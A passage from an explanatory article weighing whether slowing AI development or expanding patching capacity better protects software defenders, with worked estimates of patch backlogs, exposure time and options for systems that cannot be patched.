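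Disclosures are less useful when they come late. A system card published alongside the model gives defenders no time to prepare, and the assessment of Kimi K3 came out only four days before the weights. An earlier forecast would help defenders more, but it would also show rivals what they could build. A developer could reduce that risk by describing the expected threat but not the training method.

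### What extra time is worth

Moussouris argues that finding bugs was never the bottleneck. Anthropic partly agreed in May. It wrote that finding flaws used to limit progress in security, but that people now couldn't verify, report and patch them fast enough. Judging by the November figures, a short slowdown would probably change little by itself. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would complete about 136 more in six weeks, or 3% of the flaws without a known patch. If they worked four times as fast, they would complete about 545 and keep that advantage afterwards.

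Installing patches faster can matter just as much. Suppose a company receives 100 important patches a year and takes 30 days to install each, while attackers need one day to write an exploit. Each flaw leaves the company exposed for 29 days, for a total of 2,900 flaw-days a year. Cutting the installation time to ten days would remove 2,000 flaw-days every year, while delaying the attackers' tool by six weeks would bring a one-time reduction of about 335.

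But some of the flaws in these counts are more dangerous than others. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5–6% of known vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. At that rate, they would exploit about 245 of the 4,458 flaws, and 136 well-chosen fixes would deal with more than half of those. Nobody can choose that well in advance, and cheap AI exploits may raise the share of flaws that attackers use. Still, good information about which flaws are dangerous could make even six weeks valuable, which is the best argument for a clearinghouse like Gold Eagle.

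The claim that patching capacity matters more than the pace of AI development is mostly right for flaws that existing models can find, because defenders already have more of those than they can fix. The claim is weaker for flaws that only a future model will find, which nobody can patch until they are discovered. A slower pace may also keep the backlog from growing, since a stronger model brings many more reports.

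Increasing the capacity to patch software requires money and people. Moussouris wants governments to pay open-source maintainers, consider making commercial software companies liable for flaws, and require companies that use open-source libraries to help support them. AI can write some of the patches, as DARPA's competition showed, but a maintainer still has to review a change that millions of machines may run. Governments could take these measures without an AI slowdown, though a slowdown would allow more time for them to take effect.

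### Systems that stay unpatched

That time doesn't help operators who can't patch their systems. A hospital may have a scanner whose maker no longer supplies updates, and a factory may run custom equipment that it can't stop for a patch. CISA told organisations still running PHP 8.1 or older, which the PHP project no longer supports, to take those systems offline until they could upgrade. A company can do that with an old website more easily than a hospital can with a scanner.

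Even when a patch exists, a system's owner may have to wait to install it. Suppose a power plant can update its control system only during one shutdown a year. A six-week delay in a new attack tool helps with patching only if the shutdown falls in those six weeks, a chance of about one in nine. A year's delay would always include a shutdown. A machine that never gets a patch would still be vulnerable after a delay of any length.

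The owners can still make an attack harder by disconnecting the machine from the internet, putting it on a separate network, blocking suspicious requests before they reach it or watching for unusual activity. Many of these steps take days or weeks, and they also protect against flaws that nobody has found. Just Security expects some organisations to move to cloud services that a few well-equipped companies defend. That would spare a small clinic much of the patching, but an attacker who got into one of those services could reach many clinics at once.
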